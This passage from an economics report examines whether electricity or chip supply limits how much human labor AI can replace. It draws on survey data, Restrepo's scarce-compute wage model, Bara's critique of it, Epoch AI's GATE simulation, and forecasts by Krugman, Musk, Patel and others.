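A low success rate also raises the energy used per solved task, but this seldom stops a firm from adopting AI. At 3% success, one fully solved task takes 33 attempts on average. Fable 5's attempts cost up to $31 each. At Couch's rate of 75 Wh per dollar, 33 attempts at that price would use about 77 kWh, or $6 of electricity. A person would also have to read all 33 results to find the successful one.

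Capability can also stop being the limit one task at a time. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. For that task, the remaining limits are adoption and the supply of AI.

### Adoption and reorganization

In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*). Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Neither figure measures hours, but the survey allows a rough comparison with the power supply.

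If a fifth of employed Americans, about 33 million people, each handed AI two hours of work a week that a colleague used to do, AI would take over 3.3 billion hours in a 50-week year, a little over 1% of all the hours Americans work. At 0.25 kWh per hour, that work would use 0.8 TWh a year, which about 0.13 GW of capacity can supply. The United States had 13 or 14 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025. The earlier examples assign 40% of that to replacing labor, and each of those workers would have to hand over about 80 hours a week to use it.

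The survey leaves out work that companies automate without any employee delegating it, such as customer service, so the true figure is higher. But it would have to be many times higher before available US electricity limited how much labor AI replaced. Even at 2.5 kWh per hour of labor, AI could replace eight hours a week for each worker before reaching that limit.

Companies also need time to rearrange their work. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but electricity drove only about 5% of their machinery in 1900 and did not drive half until around 1920. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The larger gains came after they put a motor on each machine and laid out the factory to suit the work. The economic historian Paul David used this case in 1990 to explain why computers had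 done so little for productivity.

Companies don't have to rebuild their factories to use AI, and some have adopted it quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But a bank that wants AI agents to approve loans still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, give the agents access to its records, satisfy its regulator and redesign jobs around them. Cheaper electricity would do little to speed up any of these steps.

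If adoption stays slow while chip production grows, AI capacity could sit unused. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware built from 2025 through 2027 could earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only 20% of it served paying customers. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. To use that capacity, customers would have to buy 2.6 to 5.3 times as much as even this trend implies, or prices would have to fall. Such a surplus would leave chips idle and push down their rents, but neither had happened by late 2026.

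### Restrepo's model of scarce computing

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, studies an economy in which AI can do any human task if it has enough computing power. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the amount of each task that gets done is

work done = hours of human labor + computing power used / α

where α is the computing power AI needs to match one human hour on that task. Computing power is limited, so the economy gains most by using it first where each unit produces the most value. The same logic applies to electricity, with the energy per worker-hour-equivalent in place of α. The tasks and values below are invented for illustration.

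| Task | Value of an hour of work | Energy per hour | Value per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | $30 | 0.1 kWh | $300 |
| Programming | $100 | 0.5 kWh | $200 |
| Customer support | $18 | 0.2 kWh | $90 |
| Warehouse picking by robot | $20 | 2 kWh | $10 |

AI takes over bookkeeping first, although programming pays more per hour, because bookkeeping produces more value per kWh. Suppose the electricity runs out when AI has taken over only part of customer support. One more kWh would then produce $90 of support work, so electricity for AI is worth $90 per kWh in every use. AI can do an hour of bookkeeping with 0.1 kWh, worth $9, so employers won't pay a bookkeeper much more than $9 an hour. An hour of programming takes 0.5 kWh, so programmers can earn at most $45 an hour. Warehouse workers still earn $20 an hour, because replacing an hour of their work would use $180 worth of electricity.

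As more power arrives, AI takes over the rest of the support work and starts on the warehouse work. A kWh is then worth only $10, and a programmer's hour at most $5. Scarce electricity therefore protects wages by leaving some tasks to people and making it more expensive to replace them in the others. The example assumes that the value of each hour is fixed and that people stay in their occupations. If bookkeepers moved into warehouses, pay there would fall as well.

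Restrepo concludes that wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and that labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. In this model, people's work always keeps some value but becomes small compared with what AI does. If AI needs 0.25 kWh to do an hour of human work, doing all 7.2 trillion hours that people work in a year would take 1,800 TWh. If AI had 18,000 TWh for labor and could do every essential task, people would produce about 9% of the total (1,800 out of 19,800).

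The result depends on AI being able to do all bottleneck work, meaning tasks without which output can't keep growing. Marc Bara's note *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* objects that some physical tasks may need far more computing power than office work, or may stay out of AI's reach. It splits the economy into cognitive and physical work:

output = cognitive work^(1−β) × physical work^β

If only people can do the physical part, labor's share of income settles at β instead of zero. With β = 0.5, a fourfold increase in computing power doubles output. Workers still receive half of that output, so the average wage doubles too. Physical workers gain from automation in this case because their work becomes the scarce input.

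Bara's example assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation as an hour of thinking, but that ratio is a guess. He cites ranges of 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for reasoning and 10^15 to 10^18 for dexterous movement, so the ratio could be from a hundred to ten million. At the H100's best efficiency, computing alone would use between 0.7 and 700 kWh for an hour of physical work. Electricity would limit robots severely at the top of that range and only moderately at the bottom. The top is probably too high, because it includes detailed physics simulations that a robot may need in training but not at every moment while working.

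### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates these forces under assumptions that users can change. One module turns investment in chips, data centers and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the second module, effective compute used for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and effective compute used for inference increases the number of digital workers on each of those tasks. The third module calculates the economy's output, part of which goes back into AI investment.

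Two features of the model slow the feedback. Tasks complement one another, so the tasks AI can't do limit the value of the tasks it can. Adjustment costs also make each additional data center more expensive the faster investors build. Users can assume either that displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining tasks or that they leave the workforce for good.

*GATE* includes energy limits among its constraints on technological progress, but none of its modules represents a power grid. The model would have to represent an interconnection queue as a higher adjustment cost, which treats a wait as an expense. That poorly describes an AI company that can easily afford electricity but can't get it before 2029, since paying more doesn't always shorten the wait. The model also doesn't separate manual from cognitive tasks or add new tasks as automation proceeds. It can show how a slower buildout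 would delay automation, but it is little help in deciding whether power is the cause of the slower buildout.

### Who says power is the limit

In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* (2025), the economist Paul Krugman argued that the United States didn't have nearly enough generating capacity for the data centers under construction. He cited xAI's gas turbines in Memphis as proof that the grid had no power to spare. He worried that companies would cut their AI investment once they realized they couldn't power the data centers, and that a recession could follow, as one did after the telecom boom of the late 1990s.

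Krugman was right about the shortage in some regions, as the PJM auction and the Texas pause have since confirmed, but companies did not slow down. American data-center demand grew 25% in 2025, and investment rose even faster. Krugman put little weight on how much developers would pay to get around the grid, although xAI was already doing so. Musk's 2024 forecast that electricity would replace chips as the main constraint was more accurate. It described late 2025 well, but by spring 2026 chips were scarcer again.

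Chip production is the binding constraint now and power is the long-term one, according to a gentic.news summary of a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. Musk put the limits in the same order in 2024. The report says chips are the constraint now because manufacturers underestimated demand and can't expand quickly. The trends in chip growth support that order, though power could become the binding constraint as early as 2027.

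Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, also treats computing power as the scarce resource. In an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) argued that the two companies will outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. If he is right, a shortage would fall mainly on smaller AI companies and less valuable uses. AI could then keep replacing the best-paid computer work while other uses wait, the same order as in Restrepo's model. It is too early to judge the forecast, but Anthropic's agreement to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center fits it.

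Amazon's Jassy still names power as a constraint, and he knows more about Amazon's sites than any outside analyst. His view also reflects his business, because a cloud company loses sales whenever a building opens late, whether or not its customers would have used the chips to replace workers.

Labor researchers mostly look for limits other than electricity. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sets out three views: AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually, or creates new ones. The evidence so far best fits the gradual view, since AI has spread quickly but few jobs have disappeared entirely. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that a task 65% done still needs a person. They also expect the economic effect to grow as AI reaches the human standard on more tasks, and each task that does so adds to demand for chips and power.
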